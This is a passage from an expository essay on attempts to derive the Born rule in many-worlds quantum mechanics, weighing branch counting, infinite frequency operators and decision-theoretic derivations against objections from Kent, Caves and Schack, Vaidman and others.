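Neill Graham, who edited the volume with DeWitt, took the discrepancy seriously. According to Kent, Graham agreed that a measurement leaving two branches would leave two equally probable worlds, whatever the amplitudes, but thought that a more realistic description of the apparatus would recover the Born rule. In his model, a large device measures the frequency of an outcome in a collection of many systems, and an observer then reads the device. The device has very many internal states, and its exact initial state is unknown. Graham argued that after the reading, the frequency is close to the Born value in nearly all worlds, counted by number.

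The result depends on what Graham assumed about the unknown initial state. If the device has $n$ internal dimensions, its possible states form the surface of a sphere in $2n$ real dimensions, and he made the probability of any set of states proportional to its area on that sphere. Kent points out that this is a natural assumption for someone who already bases probabilities on the standard weights. Someone who thinks counting is fundamental has no reason to adopt it, and cannot use laboratory data to support it, because the argument is meant to explain those data. Kent therefore judges the argument circular.

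Kent's second objection seems at least as damaging. Laboratories seldom measure a frequency directly. They record single results one after another, and if the measurements are independent, the count of worlds can match the Born rule over a whole series only if it matches for each measurement. For a spin with squared amplitudes 2/3 and 1/3, the apparatus would have to split into twice as many worlds for one result as for the other, and that ratio would have to change whenever someone prepared the spin differently. Kent calls this "patently absurd", and nothing in Graham's assumptions about the device would produce such a split.

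Branch counting thus gives "most observers" a clear meaning, but it predicts the wrong statistics. Weighting the branches corrects this, although Everett did not say why an observer should care about a branch's weight.

### From the ensemble to its members

The infinite frequency operator does not clearly avoid this choice, although its eigenvalue equation leaves no deviant weight to explain away. Kent credits Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann with a new result, a way to *calculate* the number $q$ from postulates that don't mention probability, but he denies that they have shown $q$ to be the probability of anything. He says they conflate two statements. The first is that $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ is an eigenstate of the frequency operator with eigenvalue $q$, and the second is that each copy is definitely up or definitely down, with a proportion $q$ of them up. Kent would accept a probability interpretation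 if the second were established, since he accepts the ordinary use of infinite ensembles to define probabilities. But only the first has been proved, and in the state $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ no copy has a definite outcome.

He illustrates the difference with an electron fired at a screen that has two slits and flashes wherever an electron hits it. If there is no flash, the electron has passed through, and its state is $|\psi_1\rangle + |\psi_2\rangle$, with one term for each slit. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the projectors onto these terms, their sum $P_1 + P_2$ represents "one slit or the other". The sum leaves the electron's state unchanged, so the state is an eigenstate of it with eigenvalue 1. By the definite-outcome rule, the electron in a sense certainly went through exactly one slit. But it does not follow that the electron went through slit 1 with probability one half. If it had, the pattern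 on a second screen would be the sum of two single-slit patterns. Experiments show interference instead, so a state can be an eigenstate of "one or the other" with eigenvalue 1 without either alternative being a fact.

In a theory with one world, much of this gap closes once someone measures the copies, because each measurement then has a single result and the fraction of ups among the results is the value of the frequency operator. Vaidman's *Derivations of the Born Rule* (2020) presents an argument of this type, due to Yakir Aharonov and his collaborators. An observer measures the average of a quantity over many copies, then measures the quantity on each copy. Because the repetition state is nearly an eigenstate of the average, the pointer of the first device moves by the value computed from the squared amplitudes. But it must also have moved by the average of the individual results. The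 two agree for every quantity only if the fractions of the outcomes equal the squared amplitudes.

The argument is no longer convincing in many worlds, because for any finite number of copies the pointer agrees with the individual results in every branch. This includes the branches that record far too few ups, where the pointer has also moved by the wrong amount. One can exclude these branches only by neglecting them for their small weight, which raises Kent's question to Everett again.

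### Why a limiting frequency does not constrain a finite record

Caves and Schack grant, for the sake of argument, that measuring the infinite collection is certain to give the frequency $q$. They still find no consequence for any real experiment, because limiting frequency is a tail property. If an infinite sequence has a limiting frequency of 0.9 for up, changing its first million entries to down leaves that frequency unchanged. A record of a million downs in a row is therefore compatible with the eigenvalue equation, as is a record with the expected 900,000 ups.

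A limiting frequency is also not enough to establish a probability. A sequence that repeats nine ups and one down forever has limiting frequency 0.9, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict each result. *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics*, written by an Everettian, makes this its main objection to Hartle, Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann. It calls Hartle's and Gutmann's proofs of the eigenvalue equation valid and elegant, and rejects Caves and Schack's case for alternative measures. But a probability for single results requires the results to appear randomly, and on this view neither those two proofs nor the 1989 paper established that they do.

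Coleman and Lesniewski's randomness operator supplies the missing property. It has eigenvalue 1 on sequences that are random in the sense of Kolmogorov and Martin-Löf, which means roughly that they pass every statistical test a computer could carry out. The repetition state is an eigenstate of this operator with eigenvalue 1 unless $|\psi\rangle$ is an eigenstate of the measured observable, so infinitely many measurements would give a random sequence and not a repeating pattern. This strengthens the program, but randomness is also a tail property, so a million downs followed by a random sequence is still a random sequence. Caves and Schack conclude that this operator too is irrelevant to any finite run.

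A defender can reply that frequentists use an idealized infinite run of tosses to say what it means for a coin to be fair, even though nobody tosses a coin infinitely often. The infinite collection in *How probability arises in quantum mechanics* is the same sort of idealization. Gutmann makes the parallel exact for a spin prepared along one axis and measured along a perpendicular one. The corresponding classical measure is that of independent fair coin flips, and the infinite quantum sequence definitely has every property that such flips have with probability 1.

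This reply answers the complaint that an infinite collection is unphysical, and it puts quantum frequencies on the same footing as classical ones. It can't do more, because Caves and Schack regard classical frequentism as a failure for the same reason. They say that their objection belongs to ordinary probability theory. The quantum program was supposed to improve on the classical one, but it doesn't on this point. The repetition states of the finite collections an observer measures are not eigenstates, and the eigenvalue for the infinite collection is compatible with every finite record.

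### Probability one and certainty

Caves and Schack also dispute the step from the eigenvalue equation to certainty. When the possible results form a finite or countable list, an event with probability 1 is certain to happen. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences of outcomes, and each has probability zero. If probability zero meant impossibility, every sequence would be impossible, although one of them has to occur. So the strong law of large numbers gives the frequency $q$ with probability 1, which is weaker than certainty.

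They infer that the definite-outcome rule is not part of standard quantum mechanics for the infinite-copy space. A proponent may add it as a postulate, but it then becomes a stronger claim rather than a special case of the Born rule. It would make quantum measurements differ from coin tosses in a way that no experiment could test.

Caves and Schack attribute the failure to the size of the infinite-copy space, but the same problem arises for a single particle, whose Hilbert space has a countable basis. For any exact point, every state of the particle is an eigenstate, with eigenvalue 1, of the projector for "the particle is not at this point". Read strictly, the definite-outcome rule would make it certain, for every point, that the particle is not there. Physicists avoid this conclusion because a real detector only finds a particle within some region. Similarly, a real experimenter only has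 the beginning of a sequence. The difference between probability 1 and certainty would therefore matter only to someone who could finish an infinite series of measurements, and the tail objection is more serious for everyone else.

Defenders can say that every use of probability ignores very unlikely events. *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics* notes that any statistical analysis assumes the data to be reasonably typical, and that any mechanism behind the Born rule must also allow exceptional sequences. In Vaidman's everyday example, the colour of the sky depends on how many photons of each kind the cells of the eye absorb. The Born rule leaves an astronomically small probability of seeing a red sky and a blue sun at sunset, but nobody thinks that this possibility leaves the blue sky unexplained.

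The reply is a good answer to the demand for strict certainty, which no theory of chance can meet. It would even make David Finkelstein's "nearly an eigenstate" acceptable if one already knew that a set of branches is negligible when its weight is small, but the reply doesn't establish that. In the run of a hundred measurements, someone who ignored sets that are small *by number* would discard the branches with at least 85 ups, which make up one in four trillion of the total, and keep the ones that contradict the Born rule.

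### How Everettians judge the argument

Some physicists still use the argument to support many worlds. *Foundational Questions in the Azores II*, a blog post about a conference, recounts the cosmologist Alan Guth's version, in which all but a negligible component of the state comes to lie in a subspace with nearly the Born frequencies. Other defenders of many worlds use different arguments. David Wallace gives two derivations of the Born rule in his 2012 book on the interpretation. According to *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics*, one starts from conditions that any probability should satisfy and the other from decision theory, and neither relies on infinite frequencies. Wallace has also objected that the number of worlds is not well defined, which would undermine Graham's approach even if it were not circular.

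Vaidman, who accepts many worlds, rejects the frequency approach partly because he thinks very large numbers are enough to explain experience, without infinity. He also distrusts dropping terms that vanish in the limit, and gives an example in which they matter. Certain optical experiments detect an object with a photon that almost never touches it, and experimenters can adjust the set-up to bring the total probability of absorption as close to zero as they like. Yet Vaidman argues that without those rare absorptions, the method's success would seem to defy common sense.

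His main reason is that he cannot find the assumption that introduces the Born rule. He imagines a world governed by an "Equal rule", under which every outcome with a nonzero amplitude is equally probable. Experiments refute this rule, but it is consistent with the deterministic evolution of the quantum state, and he doesn't see how taking the number of measurements to infinity could rule it out. Aharonov and Reznik's premise that results are stable under small perturbations would exclude it, but as Vaidman says, that is an additional assumption. The premise conflicts with the Equal rule because under that rule even a minute nonzero amplitude makes a large difference.

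Caves and Schack's point about certainty suggests that the missing assumption might lie elsewhere, in extending the definite-outcome rule to infinite collections, where no observer can check it. This extension excludes the Equal rule. The Equal rule obeys the definite-outcome rule for every finite collection, because an eigenstate has only one possible outcome and the Equal rule gives that outcome probability 1. The two rules conflict only for an infinite collection. With $q = 0.9$, the definite-outcome rule makes the limiting frequency 0.9, while the Equal rule, applied to one copy at a time, makes it one half with probability 1.

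## Attempts to repair the argument and its place in the many-worlds debate

### An infinite ensemble in real space

Aguirre and Tegmark (2010), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, try to repair the argument by supposing that infinitely many identical observers each measure one copy of the system, since no single observer could measure them all. According to the theory of inflation, space expanded exponentially early in its history. In many versions of the theory, the expansion never stops everywhere, and it produces infinite regions with the same statistical properties throughout. If a finite volume can take only finitely many distinguishable configurations, as some ideas in quantum gravity suggest, every laboratory in such a region has infinitely many exact copies. By one estimate, the nearest copy of our whole observable universe is within $10^{10^{115}}$ metres. Whenever an experimenter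 prepares a system in $|\psi\rangle$, infinitely many indistinguishable experimenters do the same, and their systems together are in the repetition state $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$.

Aguirre and Tegmark then introduce a "confusion operator" $C_N$. It is the projector onto all sequences whose frequency differs from $q$ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, so it picks out the part of the state in which people would be misled about the Born rule. They show that

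$$\big\|C_N|\Psi_N\rangle\big\|^2 \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}.$$

For ten thousand copies and a margin of 0.05, the bound is about $4\times10^{-22}$. It shrinks exponentially, whereas the squared error in the Finkelstein–Hartle theorem shrinks only as $1/N$. For infinitely many copies the confused part has length zero, and Aguirre and Tegmark assume that two vectors represent the same state if they differ only by a vector of length zero. In every remaining term of the superposition, a fraction $q$ of the experimenters find outcome 0. Any finite record also turns up with its Born frequency in every term, so no finite amount of statistics could tell the terms apart. They conclude that collapse makes no observable difference and that Everett's many worlds are in effect one world. (A quantum measurement settled the order of the two authors' names, so by their account half of the otherwise identical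 worlds have the other order.)

This version answers the tail-property objection well. The relevant frequency is now the fraction of an observer's copies who get a given result in the same measurement, rather than the limit of one observer's own record, and it applies to finite records too. All the copies count equally, so there is no need to explain why an observer on a low-weight branch matters less.

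Kent had considered a similar idea in 1990, applying the frequency theorem to an infinite ensemble of identical universes, or to one system that returns to the same state infinitely often. He argued that in both cases the theorem describes physics only as it would appear to "supernatural observers", who could read off the eigenvalues of frequency operators directly. These observers would find the world entirely deterministic, and their data would not explain why ordinary observers see definite events that follow probabilistic laws. Aguirre and Tegmark partly answer this objection. Their experimenters are inside the ensemble, and decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings suppresses interference between outcomes, leaves each one with a definite record in each term of the superposition. But only a supernatural observer could see that the fraction is $q$, and an ordinary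 observer still needs a reason to regard herself as equally likely to be any of the copies.

Page (2009), in *The Born Rule Dies*, shows why the Born rule cannot provide that reason. He considers two regions, each containing an observer who sees 0 or 1, and the probability that "I see 0" when the observer can't tell which region she is in. This probability should be 1 in the state $|00\rangle$ and 0 in the state $|11\rangle$. It should be 1/2 in any superposition of $|01\rangle$ and $|10\rangle$, because exactly one observer sees each result. The Born rule would have to obtain these values from a projector. But within the plane of $|01\rangle$ and $|10\rangle$, a projector keeps everything, removes everything or keeps a single direction, and a state along that direction gets probability 1, so no projector gives 1/2 throughout the plane. Page adds that classical physics has the same difficulty,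 since both observations occur in a large enough classical universe.

The average $\langle\Psi|F_2|\Psi\rangle$ of the frequency operator does have the values Page asks for. But $F_2$ is not a projector, and treating its average as a probability combines branch weights with a count of observers. For finitely many copies, Aguirre and Tegmark combine them by multiplying the weight of the terms with $n$ zeros by $n/N$, the chance of being one of those $n$ observers, and summing over $n$, which gives $q$. In infinite space the count is the same in every remaining term, so the weights are no longer needed.

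They are still needed, though, to decide which terms remain. $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ is orthogonal to every individual sequence, so discarding zero-length terms one at a time would discard the entire state. Aguirre and Tegmark acknowledge this and group the terms by what they predict before comparing lengths. Counting also becomes ambiguous when infinitely many experimenters see each result. Counting outwards in ever larger spheres gives $q$, but pairing each experimenter who saw 0 with one who saw 1 gives one half. Using spheres is natural in a uniform space, but it is a further assumption. Inflation, which produces the space that is supposed to explain quantum probabilities, also depends on quantum fluctuations itself. Aguirre and Tegmark consider several responses, including keeping the Born rule as an axiom for those early processes, which would give up much of the derivation.

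A smaller extension removes the requirement that all the copies be in the same state. Brits (2019) proves in *Less is More* that a universal state with infinitely many degrees of freedom, prepared in any way, contains no histories that violate the Born rule. The ensemble is therefore less contrived, but it must still be infinite.

### Rebuilding the limit

Other repairs change only the mathematics. R. A. Van Wesep proved the uniqueness theorem for properties of infinite sequences in 2006 and, as Landsman reports, went on to claim that it removes every remaining objection to many worlds. The theorem applies to any infinite series of compatible yes-or-no questions, such as the binary digits of a single particle's position, so it doesn't require infinitely many systems. If the particle's state is spread evenly over a box of length 1, the proposition that half of all the digits are 1s is true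 in Hartle's strict sense. A limiting frequency is therefore no stranger than an exact position, but the proposition doesn't constrain the first hundred digits. Landsman is sceptical of the larger claim, and notes that leading Everettians were by then deriving the Born rule in a completely different way.

Landsman also has an objection of his own to the earlier derivations, which is that they rely on the definite-outcome rule. Many specialists blame the measurement problem on the idea that a quantity has a definite value only in an eigenstate, because a pointer that has just measured a superposed system is then in no definite position. He therefore replaces the infinite-copy space with a controlled limit of finite collections. For any two observables $A$ and $B$ of a single copy, let $A_N$ and $B_N$ be their averages over $N$ copies. Operators on different copies commute, so only $N$ of the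 $N^2$ pairs contribute to

$$A_NB_N - B_NA_N = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\left(A^{(r)}B^{(r)} - B^{(r)}A^{(r)}\right),$$

and the difference shrinks as $1/N$. In the limit all such averages commute, as classical quantities do. Each becomes an ordinary function on the set of states of one copy, and the frequency operator becomes the function whose value at $|\psi\rangle$ is $q$. A classical quantity has a sharp value at every point of its state space, so the frequency is $q$, without any appeal to the definite-outcome rule.

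Landsman intends this as an account of Niels Bohr's view that experimenters must describe their results in classical terms, and it works as one. He makes no claim about the probability of a single result. The argument is less useful to an Everettian, who describes the apparatus by a quantum state too. A critic can also object that the interpretation of $q$ depends on the Born rule. Landsman defines the value of the limiting function as the limit of $\langle\Psi_N|F_N|\Psi_N\rangle$, which equals $q$ for every $N$, but physicists use the Born rule to identify this number with the average result of many measurements.

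### Removing the lightest branches

For a finite number of measurements, one can try to argue that branches below some weight do not exist or contain no observers. Robert Geroch proposed in 1984 that physicists state predictions by saying which regions are "precluded", meaning that the wave function becomes small there. Kent replied that this leaves "small" undefined and can't express the simplest probabilistic predictions, such as that a spin measurement has two equally likely results.

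Buniy, Hsu and Zee, in *Discreteness and the origin of probability in quantum mechanics*, give the threshold a physical basis. If there is a shortest possible length, nobody can orient a magnet with perfect precision, so nobody can prepare a spin in a perfectly precise state. They suggest that quantum states are discrete, like numbers that a computer rounds off. Suppose two states of one copy are indistinguishable when they are closer than $\eta$. The repetition states of $N$ copies are then indistinguishable when closer than about $\sqrt{N}\,\eta$, and Buniy and colleagues assume that any component shorter than this drops out. For an extremely fine grain of $\eta = 10^{-100}$ and $N = 10^{160}$ outcomes, roughly one for every proton-sized cell of spacetime in the observable universe, the threshold for squared norm is $10^{-40}$. With $q = 0.9$, the surviving branches have overall frequencies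 within about $4\times10^{-80}$ of 0.9.

The threshold has to apply to groups of branches, because applying it to single branches would remove them all. With $q = 0.9$, even the branch with the largest norm falls below the threshold after about 4,300 measurements. Buniy and colleagues add up all the branches whose overall frequency is too far from $q$ and discard the total, but they don't explain why the cutoff should apply to branches grouped by frequency. Their conclusion that the Born rule holds on *every* surviving branch is also too strong. Branches containing a run of a hundred measurements with fifty of each outcome can survive, because such a run has a total squared norm of $5\times10^{-24}$, far above the threshold, and hardly affects a frequency taken over $10^{160}$ outcomes.

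But the cutoff would change what most observers see. Among long sequences in which nine tenths of all the entries are 0, the great majority by number have about ninety 0s in any particular hundred entries. Counting the sequences that survive the cutoff would therefore give the Born rule, the result Graham wanted from counting worlds. But physics may not provide the cutoff. *Does Probability become Fuzzy in Small Regions of Spacetime?* (2007) shows that the argument from discrete spacetime to discrete states applies equally to someone trying to determine the bias of a loaded coin, and nobody would infer that the coin's rarer sequences cannot occur.

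Robin Hanson looked for a cutoff in ordinary quantum dynamics. Decoherence makes interference between branches very small without eliminating it. Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal is that the remaining interference can overwhelm a branch with a small enough weight. Leakage from much heavier branches then dominates that branch's evolution, and its observers are destroyed or end up remembering events from a heavier branch. Hanson therefore counts only the branches above the cutoff.

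Hanson's proposal reproduces the Born rule only if the cutoff on branch weight lies close to where the total weight of the branches peaks. Let $n(x)$ be the number of branches whose weight has logarithm $x$, so their total weight is $e^x n(x)$. Where this total peaks, $n(x)$ falls off as $e^{-x}$. A further outcome with squared amplitude $q$ adds $\ln q$ to the logarithm of the weight of every branch that records it, which multiplies the number of those branches above a cutoff at the peak by $q$. Outcomes with squared amplitudes 0.9 and 0.1 then leave nine surviving branches with the first outcome for every one with the second. A much lower cutoff would bring the numbers closer to equality, and a much higher one would favour the heavier outcome too strongly. The proposal therefore depends on a conjecture about how decoherence works in realistic systems, but it doesn't require interpreting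 weight as probability.

### Counting microstates of equal amplitude

Saunders, in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, keeps every branch but counts them differently. He starts from the statistical mechanics of gases. Ludwig Boltzmann divided the possible states of a gas into cells of equal volume and took the probability of a condition to be its share of the cells. J. Willard Gibbs instead imagined a large ensemble of gases, which suggests drawing the cells so that each contains an equal share of the ensemble. In quantum mechanics, the cells divide a continuous quantity, such as the positions of the particles in an apparatus. Each cell picks out a part of the total state. If the cells are coarse enough for these parts to decohere, Saunders calls the parts microstates.

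Boltzmann's method would count the cells of equal volume in which the amplitude isn't zero. Saunders shows that this rule gives inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the state is nonzero in three cells of equal volume, so the first has probability 1/3. The boundary between the other two can be redrawn, keeping their volumes equal, so that one of them contains all of the remaining state. Only two cells then count, so the first has probability 1/2, although nothing physical has changed.

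He therefore follows Gibbs and divides the state into $n$ microstates of equal amplitude. They are mutually orthogonal, so by Pythagoras each has squared norm $1/n$. With $q = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, nine microstates contain outcome 0 and one contains outcome 1. With $n = 7$ the division isn't exact. Six microstates lie wholly within outcome 0 and the seventh is a superposition of both outcomes, so the probability of outcome 0 lies between 6/7 and 1. The interval contains 0.9 for every $n$ and every choice of microstates, so the different counts never conflict.

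Graham's rule uses the amplitude only to decide whether an outcome has a branch, whereas Saunders uses it to draw the boundaries between branches. He answers the obvious objection that this assumes the Born rule by replying that amplitude is a basic physical quantity, which physicists use to describe interference without mentioning probability. His rule also avoids the fourth-power alternative in its original form, because microstates with equal amplitudes have equal fourth powers too. However, consistency alone doesn't select his rule. Cells with equal integrals of $|\psi|^4$ would also give counts that never conflict, since integrals over separate cells add up. Those integrals depend on the choice of coordinates and not just on the length of each microstate. This is a good reason to prefer Saunders's rule, but it rests on the naturalness of amplitude rather than on consistency.

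Counting microstates meets both the objection to infinite ensembles and Kent's complaint that weight has no physical meaning, because weight becomes a proportion of things that exist. An observer still sees only one member of the ensemble at each measurement, and Saunders accepts that the observer needs a reason to let the proportions guide her expectations. His first reason is that before the measurement she stands in the same physical relation to every microstate, so it is reasonable to give more consideration to an outcome that occurs in more of them. The second comes from decision theory.

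### Routes that start from a single measurement

The best-known Everettian derivations of recent decades begin with outcomes of equal amplitude and reduce every other case to this one. If the state is $\sqrt{0.9}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{0.1}\,|1\rangle$, an experimenter can let outcome 0 trigger a second process with nine equally weighted results. This leaves ten terms of amplitude $\sqrt{0.1}$, nine of which contain outcome 0. Saunders observes that his microstates provide such terms without any special preparation. The derivations give different reasons why equal amplitudes should mean equal probabilities and why the second process shouldn't change the probability of outcome 0.

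David Deutsch argued in 1999 that the Born rule follows from principles of rational choice. An agent who believes in many worlds still has to decide which bets to accept, knowing that some of her successors will win and others will lose. *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (Wallace 2005) simplified Deutsch's proof and weakened its assumptions. The key assumption is that a rational agent cares about what her successors receive, and is indifferent to how the apparatus produces those rewards or how many further branches form. It follows that she must weigh the rewards by squared amplitude. This gives squared amplitude a role in guiding action even for a single measurement, which the frequency theorem did not do. Critics reply that indifference to further branching rules out branch counting by assumption. They also call the argument circular because it presupposes branches, and decoherence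 produces separate branches only if one may neglect small amplitudes. Saunders notes that his own account and Everett's face the same objection, and answers that interference is a physical process that occurs whether or not anyone measures it.

Wojciech Zurek's argument relies on entanglement. Suppose a system and its environment are in the state

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|e_0\rangle + |1\rangle|e_1\rangle\big).$$

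Swapping $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ in the system changes the joint state, but then swapping $|e_0\rangle$ and $|e_1\rangle$ in the environment restores it. Zurek assumes that an operation on the environment alone can't affect the system's probabilities. Since the environment swap restores the original state, the system swap can't have changed those probabilities either, and the two outcomes must be equally probable. The argument uses a physical symmetry and needs only one system, whereas the frequency theorem needs infinitely many systems. Maximilian Schlosshauer and Arthur Fine objected in 2005 that the argument assumes from the start that outcomes have probabilities and that the quantum state determines them. These assumptions are a large part of what needs explaining in a theory where every outcome occurs.

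The remaining approach treats probability as an observer's uncertainty about which branch she is on. After a measurement but before she looks at the result, she may have this uncertainty even if she knows the whole universal state. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll derive the Born rule for this self-locating uncertainty from the principle that her degrees of belief shouldn't depend on what happens to the rest of the universe. Branch counting violates the principle, because a process elsewhere can split one branch into nine and leave another whole. Sebens and Carroll's account gives the observer something to be uncertain about even for one measurement, and it resembles Aguirre and Tegmark's without the infinite space. The charge of circularity concerns the principle, which in practice means that her beliefs should depend only on the reduced state, the standard mathematical summary of one part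 of a larger system. Physicists accept that summary because it gives the correct probabilities for every measurement on the part, and they calculate those probabilities with the Born rule.
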